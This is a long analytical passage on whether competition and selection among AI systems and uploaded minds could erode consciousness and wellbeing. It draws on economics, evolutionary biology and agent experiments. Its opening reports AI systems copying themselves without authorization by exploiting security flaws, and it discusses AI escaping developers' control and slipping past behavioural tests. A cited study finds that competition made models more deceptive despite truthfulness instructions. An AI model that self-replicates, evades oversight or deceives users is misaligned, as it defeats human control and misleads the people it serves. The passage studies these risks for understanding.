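The disagreement continued in 2026. In a paper on "evolvable AI", the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, selfish replication in open environments reliably leads to cheating and deception, even in very simple systems. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, classed the evolutionary methods that laboratories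 use to improve models and prompts as domestication, because humans set the benchmarks and control reproduction.

The biologists' best reply is that breeding AI could weaken developers' control over its reproduction. A diagram in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts AI with farm animals. Farmers selected for traits that did not affect their control over the animals' reproduction, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it escape control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, added that developers judge complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that breeders judged dogs in the same way for millennia without understanding genetics. This is true, but it doesn't answer the point about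 intelligence, because dogs could not work out what breeders were selecting for.

Müller and colleagues also report that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instruction, and have made unauthorized copies by exploiting security flaws. They don't attribute this ability to evolution. Selection could act on such copies only if they survived, varied and copied themselves again over many generations. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) therefore call for a measurable test of when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

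The comparison with breeding is a good objection to Hendrycks's argument but a much weaker one to Bostrom's, because nobody would breed free uploads, who would decide for themselves whether to make copies. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent machines would plan their own evolution, but a million minds can each plan their own copies without anyone planning the population as a whole. They also accept that market competition can have results nobody intended.

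Breeders might also select for the traits that Bostrom fears. A customer who wants her accounts done has little reason to pay extra for an accountant that enjoys music. An obedient mind that only worked would not threaten its owner, and could spread because people chose it.

### Selection or mere change?

A population can lose a trait without any selection against it. Suppose that half of a hundred uploads play for ten hours a week and the other half never play, so the average is five hours. If each player leaves one successor and each non-player leaves three, the average falls to two and a half hours through selection. But it would fall just as far if every upload left two successors and the successors of the players all read a book that persuaded them to halve their hours of play. The Price equation, which Hendrycks used to argue that evolution does not require biology, separates these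 cases:

Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*W*

Here *z* is an individual's hours of play, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, and *Z* and *W* are the population averages. Δ*z* is the difference between an individual's hours and its successors' average hours. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), measures whether individuals who play more leave more successors, and it accounts for the whole fall when the players leave fewer successors. The expectation, E(*w*Δ*z*), accounts for the whole fall when the book changes their habits. Bostrom's remedy, changing the fitness function, counteracts selection but might do little about a persuasive book.

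Even a difference in reproduction does not prove selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains that the difference between the types must cause the difference in reproduction. If a fire destroyed a data centre where most of the players lived, they would leave fewer successors through bad luck, which biologists call drift. One way to rule out luck is to repeat the process and see whether the same type keeps leaving more successors.

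Researchers looking for selection among AI systems must also decide what counts as an individual. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the individuals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares the training of one model to the growth of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to selection pressures.

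Competition may change models without natural selection. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win customers, voters and social media users in simulations, without letting some models reproduce more than others. A 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

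Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, looked for evolution outside the laboratory, among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share and adapt one another's models. Reproduction there is very unequal. One IBM model had eighteen direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own. Models in the same family resembled each other, as heredity requires. But two models adapted from the same parent tended to be more similar to each other than to the parent. Random changes should have the opposite effect, so developers probably tend to make the same changes, such as narrowing a multilingual model to English. Laufer and colleagues suspect that markets and developers' habits drive these trends, but their data don't show that English-only models leave more descendants. They also compared descriptions of the models,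 such as their licences and languages, rather than the models' behaviour.

An experiment can separate selection from other changes more cleanly. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had populations of twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answer arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the rules of the market, so they could not plan to survive.

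In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token, or fragment of text, they wrote. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per question, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. The researchers also ran a neutral version without money, removing two agents at random each round and replacing them with reworded copies of randomly chosen survivors. They ran each version ten times.

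| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per question, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The neutral version shows the effects of rewording and chance without selection. Accuracy rose there too, though the rise was not statistically significant, so selection may not explain all of the improvement in the market with fines. In the market that charged for tokens, selection pushed accuracy down although rewording, if anything, pushed it up. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral version. Pilgrim and colleagues concluded that selection explained every change in the two markets except the rise in token use in the market with fines.

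The experiment shows that selection can act on designed agents without their knowledge, but the researchers built the markets to make this happen. The agents never interacted, and few real customers would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten, although some might if they couldn't check the answers.

The loss of accuracy is the result most relevant to Bostrom's argument. The market that charged for tokens did not penalize accuracy, but accuracy still collapsed, because agents that wrote out their reasoning got more answers right and also used more tokens. The agents that survived had prompts such as "You are a silent calculator". Consciousness or play could disappear in the same way, without anyone selecting against it, if it depended on something that used too many resources.

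## Fast copying and the return of subsistence incomes

Expensive habits mainly threaten those who can't afford them. The wordy agents in the simulated market went bankrupt, but a rich person can keep a piano and an unprofitable vineyard for life. If posthumans were rich, competition might take a very long time to change how they lived. Their technology would be far more productive than today's, so Bostrom needs a reason to expect them to be poor, and he finds one in the economics of population.

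### Why incomes rose

In 1798 the English political economist Thomas Malthus argued that population can grow faster than output, and that wages then fall to little more than people need to survive. If a better plough raises farm incomes, more of the farmers' children live to adulthood and compete for the same land and jobs, and wages fall until families can only just replace themselves. A Malthusian economy can keep becoming more productive without making anybody richer for long, because each improvement ends up feeding more people. *WEEK 2* (2026), a page of course notes by the economic historian Brad DeLong, describes farming societies from 5000 BC to AD 1500 in these terms.

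Malthus was "very definitely and obviously wrong" about what happened after he wrote, according to *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a post on the historian's blog ACOUP. He was writing at the start of Britain's demographic transition, when death rates had begun to fall but birth rates had not, and he took the resulting rapid population growth to be permanent. Birth rates later fell too, and output has grown faster than population for most of the two centuries since.

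Bostrom accepts this record but traces it to two conditions that might not last: people want few children, and they cannot have them quickly.

Bostrom calls the first an "evolutionary disequilibrium". A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would probably do best to donate as much sperm as sperm banks would take, and a woman could donate eggs. Few people do either, and many couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Humans inherited desires for sex and for raising children, which were enough to produce large families before modern contraception, but not much desire for descendants as such. Bostrom expects that if technology and society stayed as they are, selection would remove this disequilibrium. People might evolve to want descendants or to dislike birth control, or a culture that prized large families might spread first.

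As a sign that culture could do this, he cites the Hutterites, a North American religious group who oppose birth control and whose women had nine children on average. That figure comes from a study published in 1953, and Hutterite families have become smaller since, so it is good evidence that a culture can produce very high fertility, but not that it will keep doing so. Bostrom also cites a twin study in which Roman Catholic women had about 20 percent higher reproductive fitness than other women. If a culture of large families started with one person in 10,000 and doubled every 25 years, while everyone else's numbers stayed level and none of its children left, it would match the rest of the population in size after about 330 years.

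Uploads would remove the second condition. A couple can have about one child a year, who takes a decade and a half to mature. Copies of uploads need no childhood, and Bostrom thinks an upload population could double in days or less. If the group of one in 10,000 doubled every 30 days instead of every 25 years, it would match everyone else in number in about 13 months. The economist Bryan Caplan calls the Malthusian model "a colossal failure" for biological humans in a post for Econlib, but he agrees that it would work for minds that people could copy like software.

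### How long wealth would last

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that uploads double every *D* days, output doubles every *G* days, and average income begins at *R* times subsistence, which for an upload is the cost of the computing, energy and cooling that keep her running. Average income reaches subsistence after

*t* = log₂(*R*) / (1/*D* − 1/*G*)

days. If copies double every 30 days, output doubles every year and income starts at 1,000 times subsistence, this takes about 326 days. By then there are about 1,860 uploads for each one at the start, while output has not quite doubled. Starting at a million times subsistence only postpones the date to day 652. Bostrom draws the same lesson about welfare: a programme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let uploads copy themselves without limit would very quickly go bankrupt.

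The illustration assumes that output grows at the same rate however many workers there are. This is its weakest assumption, because copies also produce output. If each new upload added as much output as each existing one, output would also double every 30 days and average income would never fall. So population growth alone does not make uploads poor. Their average income falls only if they also compete for something that grows more slowly than their population, such as customers, energy or matter.

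In the very long run that condition is hard to escape. Bostrom points out that even if civilization expanded in all directions at the speed of light, its resources would grow only polynomially, while an unchecked population can grow exponentially. The volume of its territory would grow as the cube of time, so it would increase eightfold between year 1,000 and year 2,000 of the expansion. A population that doubled only once a century, which is slow even for humans, would grow 1,024-fold over the same period, and each member's share of the resources would fall to 1/128 of what it had been.

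### The contract lawyer

Wages could fall long before matter ran out. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that engineers would learn to emulate a brain before they understood intelligence well enough to design it. Investors would then pay to create uploads because uploads could be put to work.

Hanson's main example is an upload who practises contract law and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her spouse, her job and her paintings, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy's life to be worth living, which depends on whether the copy's wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages were well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of her brain and body, repay the loan from her earnings and still be glad to exist.

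Suppose hardware and loan payments cost $10,000 a year per copy, and contract lawyers earn $100,000. An upload who finds life worth living on $15,000 would keep agreeing to be copied until competition among the copies brought the wage down to $15,000. Lawyers who wouldn't work for less than $50,000 would lose their jobs along the way. If another upload of equal skill was content with $11,000, her copies would displace the first upload's. The wage would end up close to the lowest that any capable upload accepted, and a large share of all contract lawyers would be copies of her. This would happen even if most uploads refused to take part, as long as the willing ones were too numerous to agree to keep wages up.

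Uploads would take longer to enter a trade that none of them had learned, but a lender could finance one upload's training and recover the money from her copies. As wages fell, firms would hire more minds and buy fewer tools for each.

Hanson saw two levels at which wages could stop falling. One was the level at which hardly any capable upload thought a copy worth making. The other was subsistence, where any further cut would lower an upload's productivity so much that she could not pay for herself. He did not think the first limit would hold for long, because copying would favour capable people "who value life even when life is hard". Investors would speed this up by lending to such people first, since they would be the most likely to repay. Attitudes to death would change in the same way, because an upload who regarded the loss of a day-old copy as no worse than forgetting a party could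 take many profitable risks that would horrify someone else.

Hanson thought that selection in the long run would favour whatever gives a lineage of uploads the highest return on its wealth, whether that is a new copy, a new skill or a rest. He therefore did not expect the poorest or most prolific uploads to win. Uploads who copied themselves wildly because they liked the company would become numerous for a while, then lose out to those who invested more carefully.

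### *The Age of Em*

Hanson developed the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which "em" is short for emulation. He describes billions or perhaps trillions of ems in a few hot, crowded cities, most of them copied from the thousand or so humans best suited to the work. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he put the number of these humans at a few hundred. The typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so the era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but its inhabitants would live through millennia. The economy might double every month, mostly because the number of ems would grow. Incomes would still stay low, because people would keep making ems as long as each new one earned more than it cost.

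Most ems would be poor in the sense that they must work for at least half their waking hours to pay for the hardware that runs them. They would still live and work in splendid virtual surroundings, without hunger, disease or pain, since such comforts cost little. In a comment under Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of the book, someone who is apparently Hanson guesses that a typical em would live about 10 percent above subsistence.

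That guess explains why low incomes matter so much to Bostrom's argument. Selection can act on much smaller inefficiencies when uploads earn barely more than they need to survive. An upload with 1,000 times the subsistence income could spend nine-tenths of it on poetry and still have 100 times what she needed. An upload whose income was only 10 percent above her running costs could not afford a habit that cost 11 percent of them, unless the habit also made her work better.

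Hanson thinks such conditions have been normal for most of history and will be again. In his 2009 essay "This Is the Dream Time", he argued that the distant ancestors and distant descendants of present humans would seem alike in living near subsistence, in fragmented societies that changed slowly. In a passage he quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Dreamtime Drift*, he wrote that rich people today have so much wealth to cushion their mistakes that they can live long and happily while acting on "crazy beliefs". In his book, he calls small families the most dramatic example of behaviour that is now biologically maladaptive, meaning that it leaves fewer descendants. He also argues there that growth has to end, because a million more years at the last century's rate would multiply the economy by a factor of 10^3000. His estimate of one doubling every fifteen years would actually give a factor of about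 10^20,000, which makes his case stronger.

Hanson and Bostrom therefore agree that present prosperity is an exception. Looking back after fifteen years, Hanson admitted he had not thought much about how hard and painful a return to strong selection might be.

### Who would be poor?

Low wages do not have to mean low incomes for everyone, because people can live on what they own. Suppose a trillion uploads each earn a subsistence income of 1 unit a year, and ten billion humans own assets that pay them a total of 250 billion units a year, or 25 units each. The median income is still 1 and the average is only about 1.24, so Bostrom could be right that average income "hovers close to subsistence level" even if ten billion people were rich. Hanson's prediction is mostly about the median.

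In Hanson's account, ordinary people would lose their jobs but gain in other ways, since total wealth would rise and they could own shares in the firms that lend to uploads. In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan complains that Hanson frightens readers by writing that humans will be "sidelined" and "earn zero wages" when his scenario gives them immense prosperity. But people would share in that prosperity only if they already owned the right assets. In 1994, Hanson advised his readers to diversify, and even to sell part of their future wages. Someone whose only asset was the ability to work would see it lose its value, and Hanson concedes that people who failed to diversify might later demand help from politicians.

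Humans would also need uploads to respect their property. Hanson compares the fear of an upload revolt to the fear that short people will kill all the tall people tonight. He suggests that short people don't do this because they know blond people might be next, and because some of their best friends are tall. He therefore wants uploads to live among humans and trade through the same institutions. Integration would probably reduce the danger, but the comparison is too reassuring, because uploads could outnumber humans a hundred to one or think a thousand times as fast.

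Owners who kept their property but spent their income on living well would still lose share to those who spent it on making copies. Hanson tells readers who don't want copies of themselves to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage".

Governments could instead limit copying. Hanson argued in 1994 that without world government or strong agreements between states, a ban would only delay the change until some country allowed it, and the change would then be more sudden because computers would be cheaper. He preferred to tax uploads and copies and give the proceeds to those who lost out, although he noted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. In the book he adds that partial limits on reproduction favour whoever is best at evading them. If a rule were loosely enforced, the copies of a single evader could soon outnumber everyone who obeyed. This objection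 is weaker for a country that closely controlled its own computers. It might keep its citizens rich for a long time, though the world's median income would stay low if most uploads lived elsewhere.

### Lineages that act as one

Hanson suggested that a family of copies might limit its numbers to keep prices up and recover the cost of its training, much as software companies charge more than a copy costs to make. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) developed this into a theory about who would win the competition. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related uploads who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

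Willingness to be deleted would be very profitable. An upload who rested as humans do might work eight hours a day and use the hardware for the other sixteen to sleep, eat and relax. A superorganism could instead save her at her best moment, then run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterward. The same hardware would then do peak-quality work around the clock. Shulman estimates that this might multiply productivity severalfold. He expected competition to drive wages down to the cost of hardware, and a lineage that got three times as much work from each computer could pay nearly three times the rent. Uploads who refused deletion and had only their wages to live on could no longer afford to run.

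Superorganisms could also teach a million copies by different methods, keep the best student as the template for the next generation and delete the others. Because the members shared the same values, the group could trust them not to make illicit copies, so it could keep its skills scarce and profit from them. It might also have an advantage in war. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but kills 90 percent of the attacker's own inhabitants. Individuals who cared about their own survival would each face a 90 percent chance of death, while a superorganism could replace its losses as soon as it built new hardware.

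It is hard to know how many people would live this way. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed her body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she would die. Opinions about a thought experiment are poor evidence of what people would do. And as Shulman acknowledges, the survey question was about a person's successor, whereas members of a superorganism must be willing to die for their siblings. But as with the contract lawyers, a few willing people might be enough.

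In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that sharing values would be worth so much, because property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the same gains cheaply. Before making a copy, an upload could agree to the terms of the copy's life, including that it would end when the copy could no longer pay for it. He points out that farmers long faced starvation if their land produced too little. Frequent deletion would also slow innovation, he thinks, since copies that had adapted to different tasks could not easily merge what they had learned. He concludes that upload organizations would be at most somewhat larger than human ones.

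Hanson's objection counts against the idea that superorganisms would grow without limit. It offers less reassurance for uploads who care about their own survival, because his alternative also ends the lives of those who cannot pay. A superorganism could stop the fall in wages for its own kind of work, but Shulman expects it to spend the profits on more experiments or other projects, so its members need not be better off.

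### A lasting population or a stage

Hanson regards many of these lives as worth living. In 1994 he compared uploads who chose to have many poorer copies rather than remain one rich self to parents who give up leisure to have children. In the book he writes that to most ems "it seems good to be an em", and he describes them as having friends and lovers, remembering success against the odds and loving their work. If he is right, the future might contain vast numbers of people glad to exist, and a utilitarian who adds up everyone's happiness might prefer it to a smaller, richer world.

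The ems' own opinion that their lives are worth living is weaker evidence than it seems, because ems who found the life unbearable would have few copies. But this selection does not show that the remaining ems are mistaken. Mountaineers are not mistaken to enjoy the cold just because people who hate it stay at home.

Caplan doubts that the selected minds would be so recognizably human. In another post for Econlib (2016), he asks why firms wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. Hanson's picture depends on the best workers having rich personalities, as Olympic medallists and heads of state often do. Such people may be better for some kinds of work and worse for others. If Caplan is right, ordinary hiring decisions would bring the upload economy close to Bostrom's world of all work and no play.

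AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so Hanson's assumption that uploads will come first now looks doubtful. His reasoning about wages still holds, because it needs only workers that are cheap to copy. Shulman (2010) had already extended his own argument to intelligent software in general in an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. But Hanson's reasons for expecting happy workers apply less well to designed AI. The contract lawyer's copies have her feelings because they have her brain, and a designed worker might not have a brain or feelings like hers.

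Bostrom uses the same economics to ask what would happen after uploaded human minds had filled the market. He doubts that human-type minds would remain the most efficient arrangement once engineers could copy parts of minds and connect them in new ways. Hanson's essay leaves this possibility open. It stops where people learn to merge copies or split off "partials" of minds, beyond which he found it "particularly hard to project". Bostrom's first scenario begins there, with uploads who hire modules to do their thinking.

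## Would competition break minds into unconscious parts?

Bostrom's first scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", begins with people who upload themselves and make many copies. Meanwhile, engineers learn to isolate the modules of one mind and connect them to modules from others. The modules might need training before they could exchange information effectively.

A common standard would make modules much easier to connect. If every pair of modules in a 20-module mind needs its own training, there are 190 pairs to train, and replacing one module means training 19 new connections. With a common standard, the replacement has to learn only the standard. Its owner could also rent it to far more customers, so Bostrom expects economic pressure towards standardization. If several standards survived, some modules could specialize in translating between them.

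Uploads then start outsourcing their mental abilities. An upload who does her accounts once a month might rent time from a firm Bostrom calls Arithmetic-Modules Inc. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that scans her goals and manages her assets and personal life accordingly. Each purchase is sensible, but together they make it hard to say what she still does herself.

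Some uploads would prefer to keep their abilities and do the work themselves. Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. Cheap factory cardigans don't threaten a knitter who earns her living in an office. But an upload who insisted on doing all her own thinking would be less efficient at her job, and on an income close to subsistence she might not be able to afford the lost efficiency.

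Human-like minds might eventually have no niche. Their replacements could be single modules, vast colonies of modules, or complexes about as intricate as a human mind but designed very differently. Bostrom points out that people already value most things above and below the level of a person only for their usefulness. They dissolve companies and erase computer programs without remorse, and a surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain harms nobody if the patient does better without it. If these replacements were also unconscious, which is a separate question, the economy could thrive without any conscious beings.

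### Make or buy

Bostrom mentions the large economics literature on when firms outsource work but does not review it. He refers readers to *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), in which Coase wanted to explain why managers direct so much work that markets could coordinate. In the Lancashire cotton industry, a weaver could rent power and a workshop and get looms and yarn on credit, but most workers did what a manager told them.

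Ronald Coase's explanation was that using a market has its own costs. His later list of these transaction costs, quoted in San José State University's notes on his work, includes finding someone to deal with, negotiating, drawing up a contract and inspecting the result. Managing work inside a firm is costly too. Essential Scholars (2023) gives the example of an ice cream shop, which should buy its ice cream from a supplier if the price plus the transaction costs is less than the cost of making it. According to a summary of *The Nature of the Firm* on Eli Dourado's website, a firm stops growing when managing one more task would cost as much as buying it in. Lower transaction costs therefore tend to make firms smaller.

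The same reasoning applies to an upload's abilities. Suppose her arithmetic module costs 10 units a year to run and she uses it 1 percent of the time. A firm that shared one module among 90 uploads could charge each about 0.11 units, so she would gain by renting unless her transaction costs exceeded about 9.9. If her language module costs the same to run but she uses it 80 percent of the time, a firm would have to charge her at least 8 units. She would save at most 2, so she would keep her own module if transaction costs were 3. Competition would probably remove rarely used abilities first.

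Software also costs almost nothing to keep idle. The upload could store her arithmetic module and run it once a month, so she would gain little by sharing one. She would have a stronger reason to rent the firm's module if it did the same work with a tenth of the computing, but she might simply buy a copy. If she replaced all her modules with better ones in this way, she would own every part of herself, yet she might be no more conscious than Bostrom's outsourcers. His scenario therefore depends less on who owns the modules than on whether interchangeable parts outperform an integrated mind.

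Coase's theory does not by itself imply an unconscious economy. When a shop buys ice cream instead of making it, the work moves from some people to others. Lower transaction costs can shrink firms to one person each, but today no further. Mental modules that could work separately would remove that limit.

Whole minds would lose to collections of modules only if engineers could separate mental abilities without ruining them. Strokes sometimes take away a person's speech and leave much of her reasoning, so human abilities are partly separable, but that is far from being able to plug one person's speech into another's brain. Explaining a task to a module would also have to take less work than doing it, and a module trained once would have to be able to serve many customers.

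Customers would also need to check the work, which is easy for arithmetic and very hard for decisions. An upload who has handed over her judgment would hardly be able to tell whether her executive module serves her goals. She could hire another module to audit it, but then she would have to trust the auditor. Uploads whose modules cheated them would lose out to more cautious ones, so competition could discourage the last stage of outsourcing. Bostrom describes the executive modules as "certified", and his scenario depends on that certification being reliable.

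### Modules that have to fit

Bostrom grants that the most efficient unit might be roughly the size of a human mind. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module that suited it, and both might have to suit the same executive module, which could make standardization almost unworkable. A doctor who tells a frightened patient about a test result uses her medical knowledge, her memory of earlier visits and her sense of the patient's mood together. If these came from separate hired modules, exchanging the necessary information might take longer than the conversation itself.

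However, he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, because computers, unlike brains, could copy single modules and send high-bandwidth signals between different minds.

AI researchers have studied a similar choice, between one general agent and a team of agents. Their results are evidence by analogy, because nobody has yet built an upload. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues for teams because their members can work in parallel and check one another's results.

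The case against teams is that messages lose information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this mathematically. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that members of a team write from *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A detective who has read a whole case file can do at least as well as one who has read only a summary, because she could write the same summary and ignore everything else. This holds only if she makes good use of the file. If she gets lost in its 5,000 pages, a colleague with a good summary may do better.

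Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require linking several facts. They gave a single agent and each of five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens. The single agent did best, or was statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for either approach to reason usefully.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found that whether a team of AI agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the task. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same tools and computing resources. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 percent better than the single agent. On a planning game in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. Teams also tended to stop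 helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. If that pattern held for posthumans, the most capable minds would gain least from splitting into parts.

But the most capable minds might also be the best at using specialists. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) compared single-agent and multi-agent versions of a medical system, using models of different sizes. With the largest model, the version with specialists did better than the single agent in five of six comparisons and tied in the other, but with one of the smallest models it did worse in all six. The smaller models often struggled to create useful specialists and write clear instructions for them.

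These teams differ from Bostrom's modules in ways that probably put the teams at a disadvantage. The specialists are often copies of one general model with different instructions, and *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that studies disagree about whether assigning a role to a model gives it expertise. The specialists also usually communicate in text, whereas modules might share their internal states directly. Studies of these teams are therefore better evidence about the overhead of communication than about the benefits of specialization. That overhead can be substantial. *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) found that neither design was better overall at grading essays, though the team needed four model calls per essay and the single agent one.

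If the best design varies from task to task, whole minds might keep the work that is hard to divide. Consciousness could then survive in part of the economy, even if modules did most of the arithmetic.

### Replicators that lost functions

Molecules, computer programs and microbes provide more direct evidence that competition can strip replicators of abilities they no longer need, but this evidence too applies to minds only by analogy.

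Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen to RNA selected only for how fast it multiplied. They put RNA from a virus that infects bacteria in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and the necessary raw materials. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and they repeated this 74 times, gradually shortening the interval to five minutes. Molecules that finished copying sooner left more copies in the next tube.

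The RNA stopped producing infectious viruses after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, it had lost 83 percent of its length. The remaining RNA was synthesized 2.6 times as fast by weight, and each molecule was 17 percent as long, so the number of molecules grew about 15 times as fast. The lost portions included instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the copying enzyme, which the researchers supplied. The molecules had to keep whatever the enzyme needed to recognize and copy them, and random fragments of the original could not complete the process.

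*Technology will destroy human nature*, an essay that also discusses the Mindless Outsourcers, uses "Spiegelman's monsters" to argue that AI systems without the burden of respecting human life might defeat those that protect it. Spiegelman's experiment fits outsourcing better than it fits this argument, because the RNA lost abilities that something else had taken over.

The biologist Thomas Ray found a similar result in software. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs competed for processor time and memory. Ray started it with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Random errors altered its descendants, and when memory filled up, the system deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest and most faulty.

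Parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions. One arose because an error in a single bit made a marker in the middle of a program look like the marker at its end. The program therefore measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, leaving out the code for copying. The offspring could still reproduce by running a neighbour's copying code. It did the neighbour no direct harm, but it was shorter and could multiply faster.

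But when hosts became scarce, most parasites died because they could not find any copying code nearby, and the hosts recovered. Some hosts evolved resistance. Others evolved to take over a parasite's processor time and use it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. Ray also cut the ancestor by hand into two programs, each lacking a part that the other had. They could reproduce only together, much as Bostrom's modules might depend on one another.

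Programs in Tierra did not always shrink. Ray could set the system to favour short programs, or to give longer ones proportionally more processor time so that length made no difference. In long runs with the second setting, programs stayed near 80 instructions for hundreds of millions of steps before programs of 400 to 800 suddenly replaced them. Competition removed functions when carrying them was a disadvantage and they were available elsewhere, and it allowed programs to grow when length was not a disadvantage.

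Microbes lose functions in the wild too. *Prochlorococcus*, one of the most abundant photosynthetic organisms in the ocean, lacks the gene for an enzyme that destroys hydrogen peroxide. In sterile seawater, sunlight can produce enough peroxide to kill *Prochlorococcus* within hours, but in the ocean other microbes remove the peroxide to protect themselves, which also protects their neighbours. The enzyme contains a lot of iron, which is scarce in much of the ocean. Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012), in *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, estimate that a cell without the enzyme needs about 0.2 percent less iron. If that made the cell grow 0.2 percent faster, the descendants of one mutant could make up 99 percent of the world's *Prochlorococcus* in less than 125 years.

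Morris and colleagues named the Black Queen Hypothesis after the queen of spades, a card that players of Hearts usually try to avoid. According to the hypothesis, organisms will lose a function as long as the benefit of the resources saved exceeds the harm. As fewer organisms perform the function, the harm increases until losing it is no longer an advantage. The community therefore always keeps some organisms that perform the function, but they need not be related to the ones that lost it. If an unrelated species supplies enough of the function, Morris and colleagues expect the mutants that lost it to drive their own ancestors to extinction. This is close to what Bostrom fears, with modules as the unrelated suppliers and whole minds as the ancestors.

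Bacteria can grow faster after losing the ability to make a nutrient, but only if they get enough of it from elsewhere. Ramesh, Fara and colleagues (2026), in *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, deleted genes that the gut bacterium *E. coli* needs to make particular amino acids, then placed a few of these mutants among normal cells. The mutants had to rely on amino acids that leaked from their neighbours and took about three hours to double, compared with one hour for normal cells. They grew even more slowly when other mutants surrounded them. When the researchers added plenty of the missing amino acid, the mutants grew about 7 percent faster than normal cells. An upload who gave up an ability before modules could supply it quickly and reliably might likewise do worse than one who kept it.

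Unlike a neighbouring microbe, a firm that rented out modules would charge for them, which would make outsourcing less attractive. But it would have a reason to supply as much as its customers wanted, whereas the *E. coli* cells leaked amino acids only incidentally.

All these cases concern functions that researchers could identify, such as copying a program or destroying peroxide. Nobody knows whether consciousness is a separate function like these, or what resources it uses. It might belong to one module that an upload could replace, or it might arise only when many abilities work together, in which case it would last as long as integrated minds did. Microbial communities keep their shared functions only when other organisms need the results. Similarly, demand would help preserve conscious minds only if they did some work that unconscious modules could not.

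## Can a system do everything a conscious mind does without being conscious?

Whether unconscious modules could take over all the valuable work of conscious minds depends on three questions that people often run together:

1. Can we conceive, without contradiction, of an unconscious system that does everything a conscious mind does?
2. Could such a system exist, given the laws of nature?
3. Would it use fewer resources than a conscious mind that did the same work?

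Philosophers have mostly argued about whether an unconscious equivalent of a conscious mind is conceivable or possible, but selection depends on the resources it would need. An unconscious system that needed twice the hardware might be possible but would still lose. If both kinds needed the same resources, selection would favour neither, and chance would determine whether consciousness survived. Bostrom's argument also doesn't require a perfect equivalent. Spreadsheets replaced many bookkeepers without matching all their abilities, because employers were paying for the calculations.

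### Zombies and the origin of consciousness

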